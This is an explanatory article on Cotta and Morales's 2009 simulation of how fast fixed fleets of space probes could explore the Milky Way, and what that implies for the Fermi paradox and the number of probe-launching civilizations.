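# Cotta and Morales's 2009 simulation of galactic exploration by space probes

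## Why the speed of space probes matters to the Fermi paradox

*A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), by Carlos Cotta and Álvaro Morales, computer scientists at the University of Málaga in Spain, appeared in volume 62 of the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. Cotta and Morales simulated robot probes exploring the Milky Way and used the results to estimate how many extraterrestrial civilizations could be sending out such probes without one having reached Earth. If the probes last 50 million years and a visit to Earth would stay noticeable for one million years, they concluded that more than roughly 100 to 1,000 civilizations exploring in any given million years is unlikely. If a visit would stay noticeable for 100 million years, the limit falls to about 10.

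Each civilization in this simulation launches a fixed number of probes, which do not copy themselves. Many of the best-known arguments about alien probes concern machines that do, and conclusions about one kind do not carry over to the other. The Lifeboat Foundation's short profile *Professor Carlos Cotta* lists evolutionary algorithms and combinatorial optimization among Cotta's research interests, which fits a paper that treats exploration largely as a problem of finding short routes between stars.

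### The paradox and the answer from distance

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations and the many places and long time available for them to arise. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, reduces the argument to two premises, that there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System and that they have had more than enough time to get here, in person or by probe.

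In support of the second premise, Cotta and Morales estimate that about 10 billion systems could harbour life, all in the galactic habitable zone, the part of the galaxy where conditions might allow complex life. They also cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion. If evolution elsewhere takes about as long as it did here, a typical civilization would have a head start about that long. Ćirković compares such a head start with the one million to 100 million years that Hart, Tipler and others allow for colonizing the galaxy. A head start of 1.8 billion years is 18 times the longest of those times.

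This argument is persuasive only if civilizations are common, and nobody knows whether they are. Researchers usually estimate their number with the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of suitable planets by the fraction that produce a technological society and by the lifetime of such societies. Several of the factors are guesses, and published estimates range from one civilization to millions.

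If extraterrestrial civilizations are common, their absence from Earth needs an explanation. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) sorted the possible explanations into four classes. The physical explanations are that interstellar travel is infeasible. The sociological explanations are that extraterrestrials could come but choose not to. The temporal explanations are that they are able and willing to come but have not had time to arrive. The fourth class is that they did come, but we do not see them now. Hart rejected all four and concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the galaxy.

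The temporal answer is attractive in a way the sociological ones are not, because distance is an obstacle for every civilization. Hart objected that the sociological answers must hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. A species devoted to contemplation in 600,000 BC may have restless descendants a thousand years later, and its neighbours may never have shared its tastes.

But "not enough time" explains little without a figure for how long the trip takes, to compare with how long ago the travellers set out. Hart put the trip at about 2 million years and divided the age of the galaxy, about 10 billion years, into 5,000 intervals of that length. For the temporal explanation to work, the first starfaring species must have taken some 5,000 intervals to appear, and humanity must then have followed less than one interval later. Hart called this "a quite remarkable coincidence".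 If the trip takes 13 billion years instead, it is longer than the age of the galaxy, so nobody could have arrived yet and the explanation requires no coincidence.

### Estimates from two million years to thirteen billion

Hart's estimate of the travel time takes little more than dividing distance by speed. In his scenario, a civilization sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, and each colony later sends out its own. If the ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and there are no pauses between voyages, the frontier moves at the same speed and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages roughly double that time, and Hart's figure of 2 million years leaves some margin.

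Eric Jones, at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, replaced the division with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with random draws. He concluded that a civilization with ships of the same speed could fill the galaxy in 10 to 20 million years. According to *Estimates of expansion time scales*, a Los Alamos conference paper on simulations of this kind, only extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or the range of the ships can slow or halt the expansion. Cotta and Morales summarize Hart's and Jones's results together, saying that a colonization wave at a tenth of light speed could sweep the galaxy in less than 50 million years. Both results are within that limit, though Hart's figure is far below it.

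William Newman and Carl Sagan thought these times much too short. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), a Cornell University report that later appeared in the journal *Icarus*, they argued that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a colonization front. A new colony may need centuries or millennia before it can launch its own ships. Jones had allowed for this delay and still found it hard to make the front move slower than about a tenth of the ships' speed. At that rate, it would cross 100,000 light-years in 10 million years. Newman and Sagan objected that Jones's model assumes exponential population growth, because its colonists are leaving overcrowded worlds.

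Their own model treats settlement as diffusion, the way a drop of ink spreads through water. They introduce it with a drunkard who staggers from lamppost to lamppost, each time as likely to go left as right. His typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so he is about 10 lampposts away after 100 steps and 100 away after 10,000. Their equations for settlers are more elaborate because emigration depends on crowding, but the frontier of settlement still advances slowly. It takes 30 million years to reach Earth from the nearest other civilization if planetary populations grow until they reach what the planet can support, and 13 billion years if populations do not grow at all.

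Both figures are times for settlers from the *nearest* civilization to reach us, not to cross the galaxy. They differ by a factor of more than 400, largely because of the assumption about population growth. Newman and Sagan argued for taking zero growth seriously because at 2 percent growth a year, even colonies spreading at the speed of light would be as crowded as Earth within 500 years, so every long-lived society must limit its numbers. They are right about exponential growth, but growth of exactly zero in every colony for billions of years is a claim about how all societies behave, and Hart's objection to sociological explanations applies to it too. Cotta and Morales quote only the 13 billion years, and call the zero-growth assumption the more conservative one.

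In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that self-replicating probes, rather than settlers, could spread through the galaxy. In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, he describes a probe that builds copies of itself from local material and launches them at the nearest stars, where the copies do the same, until they have covered every star in the galaxy. Tipler estimated that this would take about 300 million years, longer than Hart's colonists would need, because the probes would travel more slowly. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a set of readers' letters about Tipler's argument in *Physics Today*, the astronomer Frank Drake gives the proposed speed as 100 kilometres a second. At that speed, about one three-thousandth of the speed of light, crossing 100,000 light-years takes 300 million years, so nearly all of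 Tipler's figure is travel time. Bjørk (2007), in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, gives Tipler's full range as 4 million to 300 million years, depending on how fast the probes fly.

Hart's division, applied to each estimate in turn, shows how much coincidence a temporal explanation would have to swallow.

| Estimate | What spreads | What the time measures | Time | How often it fits into 10 billion years |
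|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | settlers | crossing the galaxy, with pauses | 2 million years | 5,000 |
| Jones | settlers | filling the galaxy | 10–20 million years | 500–1,000 |
| Newman and Sagan, growing populations | settlers | nearest civilization's front reaching Earth | 30 million years | about 330 |
| Newman and Sagan, zero growth | settlers | nearest civilization's front reaching Earth | 13 billion years | less than 1 |
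| Tipler | self-replicating probes | exploring every star | 4–300 million years | 33–2,500 |

Only zero growth makes the temporal explanation comfortable. Tipler's slowest probes leave it awkward, and everything else leaves it close to Hart's verdict.

### Settlers, fixed fleets and fleets that grow

Even if settlers spread as slowly as in Newman and Sagan's zero-growth model, their probes might still have reached Earth. Cotta and Morales start their paper from the point that a civilization can send signals or probes well ahead of its colonists. A probe can start the next leg of its journey without waiting for a colony to grow. Defending the temporal explanation therefore also requires an estimate of how fast probes explore, which depends heavily on whether the fleet grows.

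In a colonization front, each settlement must build up people and industry before it launches ships, so the speed of the front depends on births and waiting times as well as on engines. The home civilization builds every probe in a fixed fleet, so the number of probes never increases as they fly from star to star. Self-replicating probes mine material at the stars they reach and build more probes, so their number grows during the search. Hart's figure of 650,000 years is for colonies that found further colonies, though popular accounts sometimes attach it to self-replicating probes.

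An invented example illustrates how far apart the two kinds of fleet are. Each of 64 probes needs 100 years to reach and survey one star, which is not an absurd pace, since a probe at a tenth of light speed covers 10 light-years in that time. A fixed fleet then surveys 64 stars every century, or 640,000 in a million years. Cotta and Morales assume 11.7 billion habitable stars in the habitable zone, so the fleet would need about 18 billion years to survey them all, longer than the universe has existed. Doubling the fleet halves the time, but to finish within 10 million years the civilization would have to build 117,000 probes at the outset. In the Málaga simulation, too, the explored part of the galaxy grew in proportion to time for every size of fleet.

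Suppose the same 64 probes can copy themselves, doubling in number every 1,000 years. After 28 doublings, or 28,000 years, there would be 64 × 2²⁸ probes, about 17 billion, which is more than one for every habitable star. But they could not have reached all those stars, because a probe moving at a tenth of light speed travels at most 2,800 light-years in that time, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Well before then, the probes around the home star would have run out of unvisited targets, and the only new ones would lie just beyond the frontier. From then on, the search could go no faster than the frontier moves, so crossing the galaxy would take about a million years, plus the time the probes spend stopping to build copies. Even if each doubling took 10,000 years, the 28 doublings would take 280,000 years, still well short of the crossing time.

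In a similar calculation in lecture notes from the University of Maryland, the number of colonies doubles every 100,000 years. After 10 million years, the formula gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, worlds, far more than there are stars in the visible universe. Here too, travel time between stars becomes the limit on how fast colonies can spread.

Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that self-replicating probes are better than non-reproducing ones for programmes that last more than 10,000 years and search more than a million stars, out beyond 1,000 light-years. They also inferred that any non-reproducing probe in the Solar System would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years of the Sun.

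Cotta and Morales remark in their introduction that exploration probes can advance much faster than a colonization front, even without self-replication. This is true of how far probes can reach, since one probe travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the whole galaxy in a million years, but it would miss nearly every star. The Fermi paradox depends on the chance that a fleet visits the Sun in particular, and that chance rises slowly for a fleet of fixed size. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, objects that models without self-replicating probes are unfairly handicapped. This objection concerns which probes a civilization would choose to build and does not change the arithmetic for a fixed fleet.

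In Bjørk's earlier simulation, on which Cotta and Morales built, eight probes carrying eight smaller subprobes each took 292 million years to explore about 4 percent of the galaxy. If Earth were a star picked at random, one such fleet would have about one chance in 25 of having visited it in that time. The temporal explanation therefore seems to hold if only one civilization sends probes. But a galaxy with many civilizations may have many fleets starting from different places, and 25 fleets like Bjørk's would together make one visit to Earth on average. Cotta and Morales set out to estimate how many fleets of fixed size, sent by different civilizations, would make a visit likely.

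## Simulating how fast a fleet of probes covers the galaxy

Cotta and Morales needed to know how fast one fleet explores before they could count fleets. The habitable zone holds too many stars for a computer to simulate every visit, so they used a shortcut from Bjørk's 2007 simulation at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen.

### Bjørk's hosts and subprobes

Bjørk's fleet has two kinds of craft, neither of which copies itself. A large host probe flies to a distant star and releases 4 or 8 smaller subprobes. Together the subprobes visit the 40,000 nearest stars, then return to the host for maintenance, and the host carries them on to the next 40,000. Bjørk calls each such block of stars a box, and Cotta and Morales call it a sector.

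Every probe flies at a tenth of the speed of light, and the subprobes pass each star without stopping. Bjørk reasoned that braking, examining the planets and accelerating again would take at least as long as the flight from one star to the next, so stopping would at least halve the number of stars visited. He thought a flyby could detect a civilization like ours from its radio broadcasts and city lights. The home world could then send another probe for a closer look.

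The shortcut is to simulate the two levels separately. Bjørk first simulated single sectors star by star and recorded how long they took to explore at different distances from the galactic centre. He then represented each sector as a point on a map of the galaxy. Whenever a host reached a point, he added the recorded time to the host's clock.

He ended the simulation once the probes had explored 10,000 of the 260,000 sectors he counted in the galaxy, or about 4 percent. This took 292 million years with 8 hosts, 1.16 billion years with 4 hosts carrying 4 subprobes each, and 15.2 million years with 200 hosts carrying 8 subprobes each.

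*Of Fermi and Slow Probes*, a January 2007 Centauri Dreams blog post that is still online, gives 9.57 billion years for the 8-host fleet to explore the same 4 percent. Bjørk's paper was then a preprint. The revised version gives 292 million years, which is the figure Cotta and Morales quote. The older figure also conflicts with the post's own estimate of around 100,000 years per sector. Eight hosts sharing 10,000 sectors explore 1,250 each, so 9.57 billion years would allow 7.7 million years per sector.

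### Exploring one sector

Cotta and Morales kept Bjørk's habitable zone, a ring between 3 and 11 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre that extends 300 parsecs above and below the galactic plane. A parsec is 3.26 light-years, a kiloparsec is a thousand parsecs, and the Sun is about 8 kiloparsecs from the centre. They also used his count of 11.7 billion habitable stars. Bjørk defined "habitable" loosely. He left out only the hottest and shortest-lived stars, counted each double star once, and did not consider whether a star has planets. He estimated that the search would take about half as long if only half the stars had planets and the civilization knew which ones.

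In the model, the density of stars falls by a factor of 2.7 with every 3 kiloparsecs from the centre, which makes it about 14 times lower at the outer edge of the zone than at the inner edge. Every sector must hold 40,000 stars, so the outer sectors are bigger. Cotta and Morales cut the zone into 1,200 thin wedges, then cut each wedge crosswise wherever the count reached 40,000. At the Sun's distance from the centre, a sector is about 42 parsecs wide, roughly as long, and 600 parsecs tall.

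The host stays at the centre of this column while the subprobes work. Each subprobe covers a horizontal slice containing an equal number of stars, so with 8 subprobes each visits 5,000. Cotta and Morales also tried slices of equal height and wedge-shaped shares. The resulting times were within a factor of 2 of one another, and the equal-count slices did well.

Each subprobe then needs a route. Finding the shortest one is the travelling-salesman problem, in which a salesman has to visit every city on a list and return home. Checking every possible order quickly becomes impractical, because 10 stars can be visited in 3.6 million orders and 20 in more than two billion billion. Cotta and Morales still expected a civilization with interstellar probes to solve the problem exactly. They cite an 85,900-city tour that mathematicians had proved to be the shortest possible, and point out that even years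 of computing would be negligible compared with the flight time.

For their own runs, Cotta and Morales settled for a method that needed less computation. Like Bjørk, they started from the nearest-neighbour rule, under which a subprobe always flies to the closest star it has not yet visited. The rule is quick to compute, but the subprobe skips some stars along the way and has to make long flights at the end to reach them.

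The program improves these routes in two ways. One moves the last star on a subprobe's route to another subprobe if the whole sector then finishes sooner. The other, called 2-opt, removes two legs of a route, reconnects the pieces the other way round, and keeps the change if the route is shorter. This swap can, for example, remove a point where a route crosses itself. The program repeats the swaps until none of them helps. Together, the two methods cut the exploration time, measured until the last subprobe docks, by slightly more than 10 percent on average.

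That saving is measured against Cotta and Morales's own routes before repair. Their times after repair are slightly longer than Bjørk's. At the Sun's distance, his formula gives 403,000 years for 8 subprobes and theirs gives 422,000. Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, say that Cotta and Morales extended Bjørk's work with algorithms that shortened the tours by around 10 percent, which a reader could easily take to mean 10 percent faster than Bjørk.

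Their formula comes from simulations at nine distances from the centre, with ten randomly generated sectors at each. The times fit an exponential curve closely:

t = a · exp(b · r)

Here t is the time to explore one sector, r is the sector's distance from the galactic centre in parsecs, and a and b are constants that depend on the number of subprobes. For 8 subprobes, a is 178,946 years and b is 0.00010721 per parsec. At 8,000 parsecs, b · r is 0.858, its exponential is 2.358, and t is about 422,000 years. For 64 subprobes, a is 36,312 years and b is 0.000082069 per parsec, so t at the same distance is about 70,000 years.

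These times are plausible because they imply an average flight about as long as the gap between neighbouring stars. A subprobe that visits 5,000 stars in 422,000 years takes an average of 84 years per star, enough to fly 8.4 light-years. Bjørk puts the density of stars near the Sun at 0.0615 per cubic parsec, or one star for every cube 8.3 light-years on a side.

With 64 subprobes, the average rises to 112 years per star. Eight times as many subprobes finish a sector only six times faster, because each spends a larger share of its time flying to its slice and back. The top of the column is 300 parsecs above the host, a trip of nearly 10,000 years at a tenth of light speed. With 256 subprobes, the formula gives about 35,000 years for a sector at the Sun's distance, and the subprobes with the farthest slices would spend more than half of that time flying there and back. Cotta and Morales therefore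 used no more than 64 subprobes in their main runs.

### From one sector to a quarter of the galaxy

For the larger simulation, Cotta and Morales used a quarter of the habitable zone, divided into 300 wedges and 244 rings, or 73,200 sectors. At 40,000 stars per sector, the whole zone would hold 292,800 sectors and about 11.7 billion stars.

Bjørk had raised the number of hosts to 200 while leaving each with 8 subprobes. Cotta and Morales raised both numbers, using fleets of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 hosts in which each host carries as many subprobes as there are hosts. The largest fleet has 4,096 subprobes, all built before departure. Each host explores its own slice of the map, which fans out from the home star and contains an equal share of the sectors. The host flies to the nearest unexplored sector in its slice, spends the time given by the formula there, and moves on. Cotta and Morales did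 not repair the hosts' routes, since most of the fleets would leave most of the quadrant unexplored anyway.

Bjørk's fleets all started 8 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre. Cotta and Morales started theirs from each of the 244 rings in turn, with five fleet sizes. They ran each combination of ring and fleet size ten times, for a total of 12,200 runs, each covering 50 million years.

The explored area grew in proportion to time, so a single rate describes each fleet. The table lists these rates with the sector times from the formula. The last column shows coverage, the fraction of all sectors in the habitable zone that one fleet explores within its lifetime, taken here as 50 million years.

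| Hosts, and subprobes on each | Time for one sector at the Sun's distance | Sectors explored per million years | Projected time for a quadrant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 years | 6.18 | 11.8 billion years | 0.1% |
| 8 | 422,000 years | 23.9 | 3.1 billion years | 0.4% |
| 16 | 219,000 years | 91.3 | 800 million years | 1.6% |
| 32 | 119,000 years | 331 | 221 million years | 5.7% |
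| 64 | 70,000 years | 1,080 | 68 million years | 18% |

Doubling k nearly quadruples the rate at first, because there are twice as many hosts and each one, with twice as many subprobes, finishes a sector in about half the time. Raising k from 4 to 8 increases the rate by a factor of 3.9, but raising it from 32 to 64 increases it by a factor of only 3.3, as the commuting inside each sector becomes significant.

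The projected times come from dividing the quadrant's 73,200 sectors by the exploration rate. The smallest fleet explores 309 sectors in the 50-million-year run, less than half a percent of the quadrant, so its projected time is more than 200 times as long as the run. The 64-host fleet explores about three-quarters of the quadrant within the run, so its projected time of 68 million years requires far less extrapolation.

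Cotta and Morales call the projections lower bounds because they assume that a fleet's exploration never slows down. In a real fleet it would slow as the unexplored sectors became scarce and far apart. A host flying back one kiloparsec to a sector it missed spends about 33,000 years on the way, nearly half the time that 64 subprobes need to explore a sector. Forgan and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale, where a single probe visiting a million stars made longer flights once fewer than about 100,000 remained. The bound holds only for probes that fly at this speed and follow these routes, and faster probes could finish sooner.

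In additional experiments with larger fleets, exploring a quadrant took roughly 26 to 34 million years with k at 128, and 10 to 13 million with k at 256. For the whole habitable zone, Cotta and Morales estimate 40 to 60 million years with 256 hosts, well under Tipler's 300 million for self-replicating probes. They suggest that a cautious civilization might prefer the fixed fleet, which is no slower and carries less risk. But the civilization would have to build 65,536 subprobes at the outset, and they do not account for that effort in their comparison.

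### Checking the figures by hand

The formula is enough to predict the rates without running the simulation. If 64 hosts each take 70,000 years to explore a sector, together they explore 64 ÷ 0.07, or about 914, sectors per million years. Flights between sectors add little time, since the next sector is usually some 40 parsecs away, a trip of about 1,300 years.

The simulation's rate is 1,080, about 18 percent higher. Most of the fleets start closer to the centre than the Sun, where sectors are smaller and quicker to explore. The Sun is in ring 191 of 244, counting outwards. A rate of 1,080 corresponds to about 59,000 years per sector, the formula's value at 6 kiloparsecs. The rate for 8 hosts also matches the formula at about that distance. With 256 hosts and 35,000 years per sector, the same division gives a predicted time of about 10 million years for a quadrant, at the fast end of the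 range Cotta and Morales report.

Bjørk's 8-host result fails this check. Eight hosts working for 292 million years provide 2,336 million host-years, or about 0.23 million years for each of 10,000 sectors. His own formula gives 0.40 million years per sector at the Sun's distance, where his fleet started. Even at the inner edge of the zone, where sectors take the least time to explore, it gives 0.24 million years, excluding flights between sectors. At 0.40 million years per sector, the total would be about 500 million years instead of 292 million.

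The corresponding figure from 2009 is 8 ÷ 23.9, or 0.33 million years per sector, well within the range of 0.25 to 0.58 million years that Cotta and Morales's formula gives across the zone. Their rate is therefore safer to use for a fleet of this size. Bjørk's broader conclusion that 8 hosts are far too few to explore the galaxy holds at either rate.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013) misquote Cotta and Morales's exploration times in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*. They give the time to cover a quarter of the galaxy as about 12 million years for 4 probes and 3 million for 8, but the figures in the 2009 paper are about 12 billion and 3 billion. The error is in their review of earlier work, where they also describe these times as very high, and it doesn't affect their own simulation of self-replicating probes.

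Using the figure of 3 million years in another argument would reverse the result, because a fleet of 8 hosts could then explore a quadrant many times over within a 50-million-year lifetime. Each host has 9,150 sectors to explore, so 3 million years would leave 328 years per sector. In that time a subprobe could fly only 33 light-years, while a sector is nearly 2,000 light-years tall.

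## From exploration speed to a limit on the number of civilizations

Over 50 million years, a single fleet of fixed size explores between 0.1 and 18 percent of the habitable zone's sectors, depending on how many hosts it starts with. To derive a limit on the number of civilizations from that coverage, Cotta and Morales needed the probability that a fleet from any given place explores the Sun's sector.

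### The chance that a fleet reaches Earth

Few of the simulated fleets explored the sector that represented Earth's. But the model galaxy is symmetric around its centre, so any sector at the Sun's distance from the centre can take the place of Earth's. Suppose a fleet leaves ring 100 and, 20 million years later, finishes exploring a sector 40 wedges further round in ring 191, the Sun's ring. Rotating the map so that this sector becomes Earth's gives a fleet that starts in ring 100, 40 wedges from Earth, and reaches Earth after 20 million years. Mirroring the map gives the same result for a fleet that starts 40 wedges away on the other side. Cotta and Morales counted these visits in steps of one million years and used their frequency across the repeated runs as the probability of a visit.

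The simulation kept the stars fixed, but real stars orbit the galactic centre. Cotta and Morales corrected for this afterwards, using an orbital speed of 220 kilometres a second. At that speed, stars at the Sun's distance from the centre move about 225 parsecs in a million years, more than five sector widths, and go more than a fifth of the way round the galaxy in 50 million years. The correction shifts each fleet's starting point by the distance the stars moved between launch and visit. It also spreads the probability evenly over the range of possible starting points, because a host takes tens or hundreds of thousands of years to finish a sector.

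Nobody knows how large a fleet an alien civilization would build, so Cotta and Morales averaged over their five fleet sizes under two guesses about how likely each size is. In scenario S1, the probability of a fleet with k hosts is proportional to 1/k. In scenario S2, it is proportional to 1/k². Each host carries k subprobes, so a fleet has k² subprobes in total, and its probability under S2 is inversely proportional to that total. Under S1, 52 percent of fleets have 4 hosts and 3 percent have 64. Under S2, the shares are 75 percent and 0.3 percent.

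### The chance of no visit at all

The launch rate, p*, is the probability that a given star sends out a fleet in a given million years. Cotta and Morales assumed it is the same for every star and constant over time, but left its value open. The probe lifetime, T, is how long a fleet keeps exploring, which is 50 million years in the main results. The evidence window, T′, is how long evidence of a visit to Earth would remain noticeable. It would be short for a probe that flew past and left nothing behind, but long for a durable beacon or for probes that sterilized the planets they found.

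For a window of one million years, the probability that no fleet visits is

q = ∏ [1 − p* · pᵢⱼ(t)]ᴺ

Here pᵢⱼ(t) is the probability that a fleet from sector (i, j) explores Earth's sector t million years after launch. The bracket is therefore the probability that no fleet launched from a particular star t million years ago is arriving now. Raising it to the power N, the number of stars in a sector (40,000), gives the probability for the whole sector. The sign ∏ means multiplying these probabilities over every sector and every launch time from 1 to T million years ago.

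With a longer window, a fleet counts no matter when in the window it arrived. The probability that none did is

Q = ∏ [1 − p* · Pᵢⱼ(min(t, T))]ᴺ

where t now runs from 1 to T′. The capital P is the probability that a fleet has explored Earth's sector at any time up to t million years after launch. The term min(t, T) means the smaller of t and T, because probes stop working at the end of their lifetime. A fleet launched 80 million years ago has had 50 million years to find Earth, and one launched 10 million years ago has had 10 million.

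Both formulas allow a sector to launch more than one fleet. Cotta and Morales also worked out Q for sectors that launch only once, and the difference was negligible.

### The published limits

Cotta and Morales called the absence of visits unlikely when its probability fell below 5 percent, and looked for the launch rate at which that happens. If evidence lasts one million years, the rate under S1 is 2.69 × 10⁻⁸ launches per star per million years, or one launch per million years for every 37 million stars. For the 11.7 billion habitable stars, that is about 315 launches per million years. Under S2, where most fleets are small, the limit is about 1,160. If evidence lasts 100 million years, the limits fall to about 4 under S1 and 16 under S2.

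These figures mean that if civilizations launched 315 fleets per million years, Earth would have less than one chance in 20 of going unvisited. This does not imply a 95 percent chance that the actual rate is lower, because that probability also depends on how common one thought civilizations were to begin with.

Doubling the probes' lifetime, T, roughly halves the permitted launch rate, as the steady pace of exploration implies. In the simulations, the limit varied as T to a power between −1.01 and −1.09. Cotta and Morales suggest using this relationship to project the limit for longer lifetimes, but it cannot hold indefinitely. At its simulated pace, a 64-host fleet would have explored every sector after about 270 million years, so a lifetime longer than that would not let it explore more.

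Cotta and Morales also estimated the distance to the nearest of these civilizations by placing civilizations at random in the zone, in proportion to the density of stars. The average distance from Earth was about 150 parsecs if there were 10,000 civilizations, 400 if there were 1,000, 1,100 if there were 100, and 3,200 if there were 10. A simple calculation gives the same figure for 100 civilizations. The zone is a ring of about 352 square kiloparsecs, so each civilization has about 3.5 square kiloparsecs. For points scattered at random on a flat surface, the average distance to the nearest is half the square root of the area per point, which here is about 940 parsecs. Stars at the Sun's distance from the galactic center are about 30 percent sparser than the average for the ring, which raises the distance to about 1,100 parsecs.

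At such distances, a civilization that was not signalling to us would be hard to notice. Cotta and Morales cite an infrared search for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture most of a star's light. The search could have detected a sphere the size of the Sun only within 300 parsecs, and it found four ambiguous candidates.

### Rebuilding the limit by hand

The derivation below roughly reproduces the one-million-year limit without the simulation's probability tables. It is a reconstruction and does not appear in the 2009 paper.

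When p* is tiny, each bracket in the formula for q is very close to 1, and the product of many such brackets is almost exactly

q ≈ exp(−expected number of visits)

Setting q to 5 percent, or 1/20, gives an expected number of visits of ln 20, or 2.996. The absence of visits therefore becomes unlikely once about three are expected, which statisticians call the rule of three. The odds change gradually with the launch rate. At a tenth of the limiting rate, the expected number of visits is 0.3 and the chance of no visit is 74 percent.

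If civilizations launch L fleets per million years, and each has a chance c of reaching Earth at some point in its life, then L × c fleets arrive in an average million years. The limit is therefore

L ≈ 3 / c

For a sector picked at random, c equals the fleet's coverage. Averaging the coverage of the five fleet sizes with the weights of S1 gives:

| Hosts | Share of fleets under S1 | Coverage in 50 million years | Contribution to the average |
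|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.6% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 25.8% | 0.41% | 0.11% |
| 16 | 12.9% | 1.56% | 0.20% |
| 32 | 6.5% | 5.65% | 0.36% |
| 64 | 3.2% | 18.4% | 0.59% |
| All fleets | 100% | | 1.3% |

Dividing 3 by 1.3 percent gives about 230 launches per million years, compared with the published 315. With the weights of S2, the average coverage is 0.35 percent and the limit is about 860, compared with the published 1,160. Both estimates are a little over a quarter too low.

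The published limit under S1 corresponds to a chance of 0.95 percent per fleet, so Earth's sector must be harder to reach than the average one. This is at least partly because, as Cotta and Morales note, the closely packed sectors nearer the galactic centre draw probes inwards, away from the Sun's ring.

The table also shows that fleets with 64 hosts are the rarest, at one in 31, but supply 45 percent of the average coverage. The limit under S1 therefore depends largely on how often civilizations build more than 4,000 subprobes.

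### Launches per million years and the headline of ten

Cotta and Morales describe their limits as numbers of civilizations exploring the galaxy in a given million years. Since p* is the chance of *sending out* a fleet, what the limits count is departures. A fleet that leaves keeps exploring for 50 million years, so at any moment there are 50 times as many fleets in flight as there are launches per million years. The difference is large, as the limits under S1 show:

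| Evidence window | Launches per million years | Launches during the window | Fleets exploring at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 315 | 315 | about 15,700 |
| 100 million years | 4.4 | about 440 | about 220 |
| 1 billion years | 0.28 | about 280 | about 14 |
| 3 billion years | 0.093 | about 280 | about 5 |

The launch rate falls by a factor of nearly 50 between the windows of 100 million and 3 billion years, while the total number of launches falls only from 440 to 280. Much of the fall in the total comes from fleets that are still exploring. Half the launches in the 100-million-year window are less than 50 million years old, compared with hardly any in the 3-billion-year window, and these recent fleets have had on average only half their lifetime to find Earth.

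None of the columns gives the number of civilizations in the galaxy, because the calculation leaves out civilizations that never send probes and counts those that send several fleets several times. The launch rate also doesn't determine how many probe-building civilizations exist at once. If each launches one fleet and survives for another 10,000 years, 315 launches per million years correspond to about three such civilizations alive at a time, compared with 3,150 if each survives for another 10 million years. The distances to the nearest civilization depend on this number, so they can't be calculated from the launch limits alone.

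Press coverage in 2009 left out these distinctions. *MIT Technology Review* titled its article *Fermi Paradox Points to Fewer Than 10 Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, a title the Lifeboat Foundation quotes in its profile of Cotta. The summary in Slashdot's *Fewer Than 10 ET Civilizations In Our Galaxy?* (2009) included the condition that evidence lasts 100 million years, but still gave the limit as "no more than about 10 civilizations out there". The paper's abstract is easy to read this way because it gives the lower limit as "~10" without repeating that it applies to each million years. A limit of 10 launches per million years allows 1,000 launches over the 100-million-year window and 500 fleets in flight today.

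### Gamma-ray bursts as an explanation

Cotta and Morales thought the fall in the launch rate needed an explanation. If the galaxy has had many spacefaring civilizations for billions of years, and probes leave lasting traces, then almost none of those civilizations can have launched any. They pointed out that this low rate needs no further explanation if something prevented civilizations from arising until recently, because there has then been little time for launches. They suggested gamma-ray bursts, explosions that each release about as much energy as a supernova, mostly as gamma rays and within seconds.

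The idea comes from *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), by James Annis of Fermilab. Astronomers see about 300 gamma-ray bursts a year from roughly a billion galaxies, or one per galaxy every 3 million years. Annis argued that bursts were more frequent when galaxies were young, and estimated that the Milky Way now has one about every 220 million years. He assumed that each burst kills most land life throughout the galaxy. Intelligence took about 200 million years to evolve among land animals on Earth. For most of galactic history, bursts would have come too often for intelligence to evolve. The gaps are only now long enough, so civilizations should be appearing in many places at about the same time. Annis compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

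Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, simulated this idea with a billion stars. In their model, bursts become rarer with time, and each burst has a fixed probability of resetting evolution on a planet. When that probability was high, hardly any planets much older than Earth had produced intelligent life. They proposed that the galaxy held no complex life about 100 million years ago and will be full of it about 100 million years from now. The explanation has the merit of applying a single cause to every civilization, which Ćirković calls non-exclusivity, so it doesn't need a separate reason for each one to have stayed at home.

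Cotta and Morales wrote only that their results are compatible with this picture. The falling limit is not evidence of bursts, because any period without visits permits a few hundred launches in total, whatever its length, so a longer period gives a lower limit on the launch rate. The limit would fall in the same way in a galaxy where civilizations had always been rare.

Bursts could explain the absence of visits in a galaxy where civilizations arise easily. If one fleet has set out every million years for 3 billion years, with the mix of sizes in S1, and evidence of a visit lasts that long, Earth should have had about 32 visits. The chance of none is then about one in 100 trillion. If launches began only 100 million years ago, the expected number is 0.7 and the chance of none is about 50 percent.

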